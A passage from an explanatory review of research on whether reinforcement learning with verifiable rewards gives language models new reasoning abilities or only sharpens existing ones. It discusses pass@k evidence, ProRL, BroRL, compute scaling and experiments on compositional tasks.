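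The advantage of distillation may have been larger than they reported. Their paper gives a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, but *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) points out that the accompanying code limited the text to 4,096 tokens. Distilled models write long responses, and their scores fell considerably under the shorter limit.

These results rule out the explanation that gains from reinforcement learning are small because models of this size lack the capacity for the missing abilities. They fit the sampling argument well. A distilled model doesn't have to find a solution by itself because the teacher supplies every token, while in RLVR the model only receives a score for what it writes.

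The comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning is unequal because a worked solution contains far more information than a pass or fail, and the models were trained on different data. Distillation also doesn't show where new abilities originate, since the teacher in Yue and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned partly through reinforcement learning.

### Lost variety or lost ability

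A trained model could solve fewer problems in 256 attempts because it keeps repeating the same approach, even if it could still carry out others. Matsutani and colleagues looked for this loss of variety by comparing base models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, by distillation, or by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 responses to each AIME and AMC23 problem, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect responses.

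Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of different incorrect responses, and usually reduced the number of different correct ones too. Distillation increased the variety of correct responses but left many different incorrect ones. When reinforcement learning followed distillation, it mostly removed incorrect responses. Matsutani and colleagues think this is why training in these two stages works well in practice.

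Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar reasoning, since two write-ups of the same method can land in different groups. A model with more correct responses also has more chances to form groups, which may account for part of the increase after distillation. This makes the decrease after reinforcement learning more convincing, because those models gave more correct responses but formed fewer groups. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, producing a greater variety of correct responses after reinforcement learning.

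To study single steps, the team then sorted the sentences from all four versions of a model into 2,000 groups by meaning and ranked the groups by how often each version used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, and distillation made it about a third as steep. For example, if a base model's use of a step halves every 100 ranks, it would halve about every 40 ranks after reinforcement learning and every 300 after distillation. The training data also differed, which may explain some of the contrast.

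Yue and colleagues tested whether more randomness would let the trained model solve the lost problems again. They raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23). This improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

Sampling at a higher temperature may not restore choices that training made rare. Suppose a solution depends on an opening that the model chooses over one alternative once in a million attempts at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.9, it would choose that opening about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would still miss it about 90% of the time. Supplying a suitable opening tests more directly whether the model can still solve the problem. Zhou and Li's Countdown model could often finish a puzzle from an opening it had stopped using,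 so at least some of the ability that disappears from pass@k remains in the model.

### What pass@k can establish

If the starting model produces even one sound solution to a problem, that proves it could reach that solution before training. Repeated failures, before or after training, show only that solutions are rare.

The counts by Yue and colleagues support their claim about where the gains came from better than their claim about a limit. In the models they tested, most of the gain in pass@1 was on problems the starting model could already solve with enough attempts. But counts from finished models can't show what other training data, a longer run or a different reward would have achieved. They trained most of their mathematics models on GSM8K and MATH, and if a base model already solves most of those problems, training on them does little to encourage new methods.

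## Whether longer and larger training runs change the result

Yue and colleagues followed one of their GRPO runs for 450 steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the common objection that such runs, which often stop after a few hundred steps, end before the model has had time to discover anything. NVIDIA tested this objection with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *ProRL*, Graphcore Research's review of the project, the NVIDIA team also complained that earlier studies relied too much on subjects such as mathematics, where models had already trained so heavily that they had little left to explore.

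### How ProRL kept a long run going

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. ProRL's results can therefore show what reinforcement learning adds after distillation, but not what it adds to pretraining alone.

NVIDIA's technical report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), lists about 136,000 training problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. The puzzles came from 96 tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. On the programming problems, the model earned part of the reward if its code passed only some of the tests, so it could learn from partial successes.

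Long runs often stall because the model settles on a narrow set of responses, and groups of similar responses give GRPO little to compare. To delay this, the team sampled at a high temperature, loosened the upper clipping limit and added a small KL penalty. But the penalty grew as the model moved away from the reference model, until it dominated the updates. So the team periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimizer. When they continued the first run without such a reset, scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply.

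The full training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Between runs, the team changed settings in response to validation scores, for example by penalizing responses that never ended. The validation problems included parts of the benchmarks on which NVIDIA later reported results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that the first version of the ProRL model trained for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, but steps are a poor measure of length because the number of responses per step varies. With 256 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, ProRL's first 2,000 steps produced about 8 million responses, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's full run.

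### The abilities NVIDIA claimed

The first version gained about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on the logic puzzles. NVIDIA also reported that, on tasks where base models always failed, the trained model had strong pass rates. According to Graphcore Research's review, the evidence came from 128 attempts per problem, and the gains were largest where the starting model did worst, including tasks it failed completely. The trained model also did very well on three tasks outside its training distribution (acre, boxnet and game_of_life_halting) and far outscored a distilled model with 7 billion parameters.

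NVIDIA also found that the trained model's responses shared fewer phrases with pretraining text. It took this as a sign of true innovation, but this is weak evidence of a new ability because a model can describe an old method in new words.

A more serious problem is that much of the 55-point gain on Reasoning Gym puzzles may come from learning where to write the answer. The model scored 59 after 2,000 steps, so it started at only about 4. According to *Scaling Up RL*, the starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic because it put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On several harder groups of puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. NVIDIA attributed this to a lack of core reasoning skills or background knowledge, and said the model might need more fine-tuning data to get started.

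### Thousands of attempts per problem

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Reasoning Gym after correcting for the format. They clarified the instructions and accepted answers in other notations, then gave both models many more attempts. In each cell below, the first figure is the starting model's score and the second is that of ProRL's first version:

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Most attempts tried |
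|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% / 96% | 88% / 100% | 100% / 100% (2,048) |
| dice | 0% / 18% | 32% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 25% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096) |
| arc_1d | 1% / 4% | 35% / 56% | 57% / 68% (2,048) |
| boxnet | 2% / 10% | 19% / 29% | 35% / 49% (16,384) |
| family_relationships | 14% / 84% | 90% / 86% | 100% / 88% (1,024) |
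| power_function | 47% / 62% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% (1,024) |

The dice puzzles show how both NVIDIA and Wu et al. can be right. Training seems to have extended the model's ability on two thirds of the puzzles when measured with 128 attempts, but the starting model solves them all with 8,192 attempts, so by that measure the same training counts as sharpening.

On graph colouring with 20 vertices, the starting model was still catching up when the test ended. Its score had risen from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. Boxnet is better evidence that training extended what the model could do, because ProRL's lead over the starting model grew from about 11 points at 128 attempts to about 15 at 16,384. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model can often do parts of such a task but rarely combines them correctly, and that training made it combine them more reliably. But Boxnet requires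 a strict answer format, so some of the lead may come from formatting.

The graph colouring result also counts against the third premise of the sampling argument, at least for variants of one kind of task. ProRL's 8 million responses average about 60 per training problem. The starting model failed three quarters of the 20-vertex puzzles even with 128 attempts at each, yet the trained model solved 88% of them on the first try. It must have learned a method on other puzzles that carried over to these.

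The last two rows show losses. A model can guess a family relationship fairly easily in 1,024 tries, so the starting model's perfect score on that task may be largely due to luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for power_function, where the answers are numbers in scientific notation.

### Gains and losses on standard benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also counted the problems gained and lost among 3,404 from standard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, language and factual knowledge. These counts exclude Reasoning Gym. The smaller models had up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at each of the others. The 14B models had half as many attempts and skipped one programming benchmark.

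| Trained model | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 16 | 23 |

The two ProRL versions each solved 2,436 problems in total, compared with 2,563 for their starting model. The second version trained for 1,000 more steps and gained 12 more problems, but it also lost 12 more. The versions also use different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training, but it gives no sign that the extra steps widened the set of problems the model could solve.

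Some of the losses may be lucky answers that the trained model no longer gives. With 8,192 attempts, even guessing whole numbers at random would solve nearly every AIME problem, so the starting model's lead on the 2024 AIME (93% to 83%) is poor evidence of lost ability. On the three programming sets, where luck matters less, version 1 still lost more problems than it gained (37 to 16), though the imbalance was milder than in mathematics, where it lost 56 and gained 5.

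NVIDIA's strongest claims are about puzzles, where the starting model was weak, but most of these benchmarks test subjects where it was already strong. The starting model solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics problems, so training could add at most 136. This explains why the gains were few, but not why the losses were larger.

Training for longer can also increase the number of problems a model loses. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5B DeepSeek model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 256 attempts per problem. On 675 olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other benchmarks, the gains outnumbered the losses at some point during training, but not at the end.

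ProRL's measures kept the model's choice of individual tokens varied, but its final answers became more uniform. On five mathematics benchmarks, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers, measured over 32 responses per problem, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that decrease is welcome, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

### More responses to each problem

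After 3,000 steps, ProRL had stopped improving much. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point with 512 responses per prompt instead of 16. They argue that the plateau came from too little exploration in each update.

Their argument uses a simplified model in which each possible response is a single token with its own adjustable score. Correct responses earn +1, incorrect ones −1 and unsampled ones 0. An update changes the total probability of correct responses, $Q_+$, in two ways. Rewarding or penalizing the sampled responses can only raise $Q_+$. The unsampled responses contribute a second term, which can be negative:

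$$S\,\big(Q_+\,U_- - Q_-\,U_+\big).$$

Here $Q_-$ is the total probability of incorrect responses, and $S$ is the probability of the sampled correct responses minus that of the sampled incorrect ones. $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the unsampled correct and incorrect responses.

Suppose a model gives one correct response with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.5, and spreads the remaining 0.3 thinly over wrong responses. If it samples only the first correct response, the sampled part contributes $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.04 = 0.0096$ and the unsampled part contributes about $-0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 = -0.015$. The sum is negative, so the total probability of a correct response falls even though the model was rewarded only for a correct response.

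Larger groups make such omissions rare. A response with probability 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, small groups made some correct tokens less likely, while very large groups made every correct token more likely.

The negative term appears because the theoretical model weights each reward by the response's probability. The real run's algorithm divides by that probability and subtracts the group's average reward, which would remove the negative term if each response had its own score. The theory therefore doesn't establish why the real run improved.

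The results below combine the paper's figures with a longer run from NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*:

| Responses per prompt | Extra hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
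| 512 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

With 512 responses per prompt, scores kept rising after the original recipe had stalled, but the difference was small. At equal compute, Liu and colleagues found that pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher across more than 10,000 test problems. This difference is statistically clear but could have several causes. Sampling more responses per prompt nearly doubled the speed of generation, so the 123-hour run sampled 14 million responses, compared with 10 million in 134 hours for the original recipe. The team also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batches.

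BroRL is good evidence that a model can keep improving after one training recipe plateaus. But its pass@1 scores can't distinguish between a model gaining new abilities and a model more reliably producing answers it could already reach.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where a run will level off. They fitted performance $R$ as a function of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

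$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the initial performance, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness. For example, a run with $R_0 = 20\%$, $A = 60\%$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 1{,}000$ GPU-hours would reach 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 3,000 and 56% after 9,000. Another 90,000 GPU-hours would add less than 4 points.

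The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that model size mattered most in the study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Longer responses and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress.

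Most runs end too early to show accuracy levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the levelling-off usually appears far beyond the compute available to most researchers. A simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount of accuracy, fitted the observed part of the runs about as well as a law that levels off, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99 for both. In mathematics, both laws gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute used for the fit, but predictions for programming and planning varied more. The simpler law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

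Neither law can show whether reinforcement learning sharpens or extends a model's abilities. Khatri and colleagues measured performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and either could produce the same curve. Each curve also describes a model whose pretraining is finished, so predicting how more pretraining would change the performance ceiling requires a law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning compute.

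### How much a pass or fail can teach

Another argument for a limit, from information theory, is that RLVR seems to provide too little information to teach a model much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text can supply up to 15.6 bits. In RLVR, a response may be thousands of tokens long, but a pass or fail supplies at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.011 bits per response, because the result is nearly always the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, which is less than a megabyte.

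The reply is that the content of the bits matters more than their number. Most of the information in pretraining text concerns wording that has little effect on whether a solution works, while a reward concerns only success. Since pretraining has already supplied language, facts and methods, a small amount of information about which methods succeed can change performance considerably. The experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this reply, since training only 26 bytes of parameters raised a model's MATH500 score by 10 points.

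If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, picking out its correct responses takes only about 10 bits, though the model still has to sample them. This explains why reinforcement learning can sharpen a model so quickly. By the same reasoning, the method cannot teach something like language from scratch, because the model would need far more information and would almost never succeed by chance.

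### Open mathematical problems

A system that solves an open mathematical problem can't have copied a published solution, but its success could depend on its pretraining, its tools and any search over many attempts, as well as on reinforcement learning. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the starting model the same problem, tools, checker and number of attempts. If the full system needed 10,000 attempts and the starting model would succeed on average once in 5,000, the starting model would probably have solved the problem too. If the starting model failed in far more attempts than the trained system needed, the evidence that reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities would be much stronger.

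## Tasks the starting model almost never solves

The third premise of the sampling argument is that reinforcing the responses a model samples does not make other correct responses more likely. ProRL's graph colouring results are evidence against it, but nobody knows how much graph colouring was in the pretraining text. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing a task, rewarding a model on easy problems, and testing it on harder ones that it almost never solved before this training.

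### Invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that transform strings of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "hello" into "helo". They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what a function did.

The researchers taught the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. They first gave the model a function's definition and an input, and it worked out the output. They then kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. To answer correctly without a definition, the model had to memorize what each function did.

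In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model had to work out nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), still without seeing the functions' definitions. It earned a reward only if the final string was correct. The training problems used one set of functions and the tests used the rest. The model had already learned every function in the tests, but had never earned a reward for combining them.

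| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions raised accuracy on problems that combine four from about 1% to 15%. This is direct evidence against the third premise, because the model was rewarded only on two-function problems but also improved on problems that combined more functions and used different ones.

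More attempts did not close the gap on the deeper problems. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that a new skill may not show up on benchmarks where the starting model already does well.

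Training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. The team had a Gemini model sort the responses to three-function problems. More than half of the starting model's failures ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function, and more than a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

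The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used, but only when the model had already learned that task's basic skills. The team fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string functions. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single functions and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

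### What the reward had to work with

The fine-tuning run in the table used the same problems as reinforcement learning but different text. Each round, the model answered the problems again and trained on its new correct answers. It never trained on its failures, whereas reinforcement learning makes failed responses less likely. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 20 times as high, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning on a teacher's worked examples would fail, because the model wrote all the text it trained on.

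Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found a similar contrast in a model whose pretraining they controlled completely. They pretrained it on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more samples. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped early on, but its gains then levelled off.

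Some of the gain in the string experiment may have come from undoing a habit that fine-tuning had created. The starting model had just trained on 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to expect only one. If the original Llama model could already follow nested calls, reinforcement learning would still have extended the starting model's ability, but part of the gain would be due to pretraining.

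*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. Each of its problems is a chain of calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), where each calculation uses the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those shorter chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation.

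The results may differ because the two studies began rewarding the model at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some pairs, so reinforcement learning on pairs had successes to reinforce. *Select and Improve* rewarded only problems with three or more parts, which a model that does not chain calculations would almost never solve. If this is right, reinforcement learning can extend a model's habit of combining skills to much harder problems, but only if the model already combines them occasionally on problems that earn a reward.

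### Ten steps in a row

A model can start solving long problems just by making fewer mistakes at each step. If it gets each of ten independent steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time ($0.5^{10}$). At 90% per step, it solves the problem about 35% of the time, more than 350 times as often.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose this as a general explanation of how reinforcement learning produces new abilities. To test it, they invented four systems of calculation. In one, the letters A to Z stand for 0 to 25, and the model adds groups of three letters position by position, wrapping from Z back to A. For example, A,C,Z plus B,B,C is B,D,B.

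Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. For some of these expressions, a starting model had failed all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those expressions at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% among that group. Luck cannot explain jumps this large, since a starting model that fails 128 times in a row is unlikely to have a success rate above about 2.3%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole expressions fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

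The training reward began near zero and rose sharply, so some of the gain may come from learning the notation or the answer format. Llama and Gemma models also became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered. But the models learned to solve many multi-step expressions without ever earning a reward for one, which again contradicts the third premise.

Training on single steps worked here but not for Yuan and colleagues. After such training, their model got about 90% of single functions right. If it had applied one function after the other, it would have solved about 81% of pairs (90% × 90%), but it solved fewer than 25%. Multiplying the accuracies of single steps gives the accuracy on the whole task only if the model attempts every step.

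Even then, the steps may not be independent. If they were, a model that solves 64% of pairs would get each function right 80% of the time and solve 51% of problems with three functions. The model trained on pairs solved 27% of those. One possible reason is that some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next function harder to apply.

In mathematics, choosing which methods to combine can be the hard part. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but that models usually failed problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

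Developers can combine existing problems into new tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These models already solved many of the chains, so the result shows transfer to longer problems rather than success on problems they could not solve before.

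Some combinations of operations remain harder than others of the same depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted Countdown solutions by the structure of their calculations. The skills models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to structures absent from training. Models learned balanced calculations such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and they stayed unreliable when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

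### Whether a composite skill counts as extension

Wang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can give a model new capabilities. They define a capability as being able to solve a problem in practice, so a model that fails despite extensive sampling lacks it. Similarly, a person who can do each part of a task but never completes it cannot do the task, and learning to complete it is a real gain.

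The opposite answer is that the model only became better at steps it could already perform. Wang and colleagues accept that it improved at such steps, and write that RLVR may not provide new knowledge. The starting model could also occasionally produce the whole solution. In the ten-step example, it has an 88% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in about 4,700 attempts.

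The second answer becomes less convincing as problems get longer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves a forty-step problem about once in a trillion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 68 attempts. No practical search would have found a solution at the lower rate, so training has extended the set of problems the model can solve, even though it only made each step more reliable.

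However, getting better at routine steps is not enough if a problem also needs a rare idea. Suppose nine of the ten steps are routine, but the tenth needs an idea that the model produces once in a million attempts. Even if training raises the success rate on each routine step to 90%, the model will solve the problem only about once in 2.6 million attempts. To solve it reliably, the model needs training that makes the rare idea more likely.

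### Long flat stretches and sudden jumps

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that need an unfamiliar strategy. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solution in this form existed in pretraining data. A factory can only remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end, and send the robot onward based on what it finds.

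In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Several training schemes for HAS gave very different results:

| Training | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Reward only for passing every test | No progress |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
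| Share of tests first, then only complete solutions | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then a jump to nearly 100% |
| Easier families, then REGEX puzzles, then HAS | Nearly complete mastery |
| Easier families, then COMPR puzzles, then HAS | Stays low |

The warm-up reward gave the model feedback on programs that were partly right. This reward was not enough on its own, perhaps because a program can pass many tests without finding the sequence, for instance by rejecting every tape. But it made complete solutions just common enough for the stricter reward to reinforce them. The model found the strategy from scores alone, without being shown a solution.

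Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word that originally described small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize. Their model did badly even on its training problems until the jump, so this is a different phenomenon.

The model may have been learning during the flat stretch. Each step used 768 responses, so 450 steps produced about 346,000. Even a success rate of 0.01% would have given the model about 35 successes to learn from. In the earlier simplified model, the probability of the rare strategy also looks flat for thousands of steps, although it rises at every step. A sudden jump therefore doesn't show that the model had just discovered how to solve the task.

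With only 128 attempts per puzzle, the test could also have missed rare successes by the starting model. The run with only the strict reward is better evidence that the model needed help, because that run began with the same model and made no progress. Still, going from no successes to almost certain success clearly extends what the model can solve within 128 attempts.

On PREPEND, a harder family, the warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution. Comparing the two sequences of easier puzzles also shows that how well a puzzle prepares the model for a harder one depends on more than its difficulty. REGEX and COMPR are about equally hard, but REGEX puzzles involve matching patterns in the tape, as HAS does, while COMPR puzzles treat the tape as a binary number.

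The team tried two ways to shorten the flat stretch, and both made accuracy jump sooner. When they put earlier successful responses back into the training groups, accuracy rose more slowly after the jump. When they showed the model its failed tests and let it continue, training became less stable. In another run, on REGEX, the model mastered the puzzles, but its performance collapsed when training continued.

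Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. It could already solve some of the basic problems, so the strict reward was enough, and success on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200. They then tested the model on problems that combined two features it had only practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity. It solved 60% to 70% of these, compared with almost none before training.

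They suggest that combining worked better than in *OMEGA* because a program can join two pieces of code without a new line of reasoning. The success rate fell below 10% on the hardest variants they tested. It stayed near zero on special cases where the ball repeats its path exactly. To solve those, the model has to notice a regularity that it can ignore in ordinary simulation.

### A few solutions from a teacher

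A developer can also train the model on worked solutions to problems it almost never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled 256 responses to every training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the team fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and measured the model again.

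On the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed across the five starting models, 538 problems went unsolved in 256 attempts. Training made 226 of these solvable, and the totals imply that the trained models failed only 38 problems that their starting models had solved. In most of the earlier comparisons of published models, losses outnumbered gains.

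The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper counts 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model's pass@256 scores imply about 53. Excluding this model still leaves 173 gains and 33 losses.

Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of MATH500 on one attempt, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that it could solve many problems its base version failed in 1,024 attempts each. The prompt or a length limit may have lowered its score, in which case training partly taught it to answer in the expected form. Ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the curriculum for this model on two of the three benchmarks.

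The experiment also doesn't separate the reward's effect from the teacher's. The ordinary RLVR runs had neither teacher solutions nor the staged choice of problems. A run with the same stages but no teacher would show what the choice of problems contributes, and fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone would show how much reinforcement learning adds. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can raise pass@k without any reward, though they used far more teacher text than the 60 to 103 solutions each model received here.

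### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can give the model a hint by showing it the beginning of a correct solution, then reward it for finishing the rest. Cai and colleagues mention an earlier version, reverse curriculum reinforcement learning, which creates easier problems by starting the model from later points in a solution.

In the earlier ten-step problem, with 50% accuracy per step and no hint, a group of 16 responses contains a success less than 2% of the time. If the prompt supplies the first seven steps, the model succeeds 12.5% of the time, and 88% of groups contain a success. Once the model performs each of the last three steps with 90% accuracy, the developer can remove the seventh step from the hint. The model then has one unpractised step and three practised ones to complete, and succeeds about 36% of the time. By continuing to remove steps this way, the developer can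 teach the model the whole solution without requiring it to guess all ten steps at once.

The hint supplies the first steps of the solution, and the reward trains the model to carry out the rest. This works well when a problem is hard because its solution is long. It helps less when the problem is hard because the solution has an unusual opening, since the model can learn to finish from that opening without becoming more likely to choose it. Zhou and Li's Countdown model had this problem.

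Removing the last part of the hint then brings back the original sampling problem. Training on the hint's text would make the right opening more likely, but this is supervised learning from a solution someone else already found.

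## How much the pretraining data and the starting model decide

Pretraining text includes worked solutions by many people, so it supplies far more of them than any teacher model does. How much reinforcement learning achieves may therefore depend on what was in that text. This is hard to check with released models. Qwen's developers, for example, have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code they used in pretraining.

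Several groups have avoided this problem by pretraining small models themselves. They can leave a skill out of the pretraining data or include it in a known amount, then apply the same reinforcement learning to each model. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the results must come from that data. The drawback is that most of these models have a billion parameters or fewer.

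### Settling on one format

In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with collections of worked problems. Each collection has a recognizable style, so the researchers could tell which one a response imitated. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written in code, each with its own conventions, while the solutions in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary sentences.

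They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during this switch, and its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

Reinforcement learning usually favoured the format in which the base model was most accurate, even if another was more common. One model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet it settled on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining text, the new model started with a similar mix of formats and was again more accurate in TinyGSM, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy fell during the switch and ended up lower than the first model's.

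Coverage collapse doesn't fully explain this failure, because it makes the best response rare while the average reward keeps rising. The two models also started with similar shares of each format. The extra pretraining text may have changed how easily the weights move towards one format, which wouldn't show up in the shares or the accuracies. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since this is a comparison of two examples.

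The amount of relevant text mattered too. Models pretrained on eight passes over TinyGSM gained more from PPO and finished with higher accuracy than models pretrained on fewer. The result depended on model size as well. A billion-parameter model with the same pretraining mixture as the first model settled on answering in ordinary sentences instead of TinyGSM code, and reached a higher final accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to solve problems in words.

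### How much exposure a skill needs

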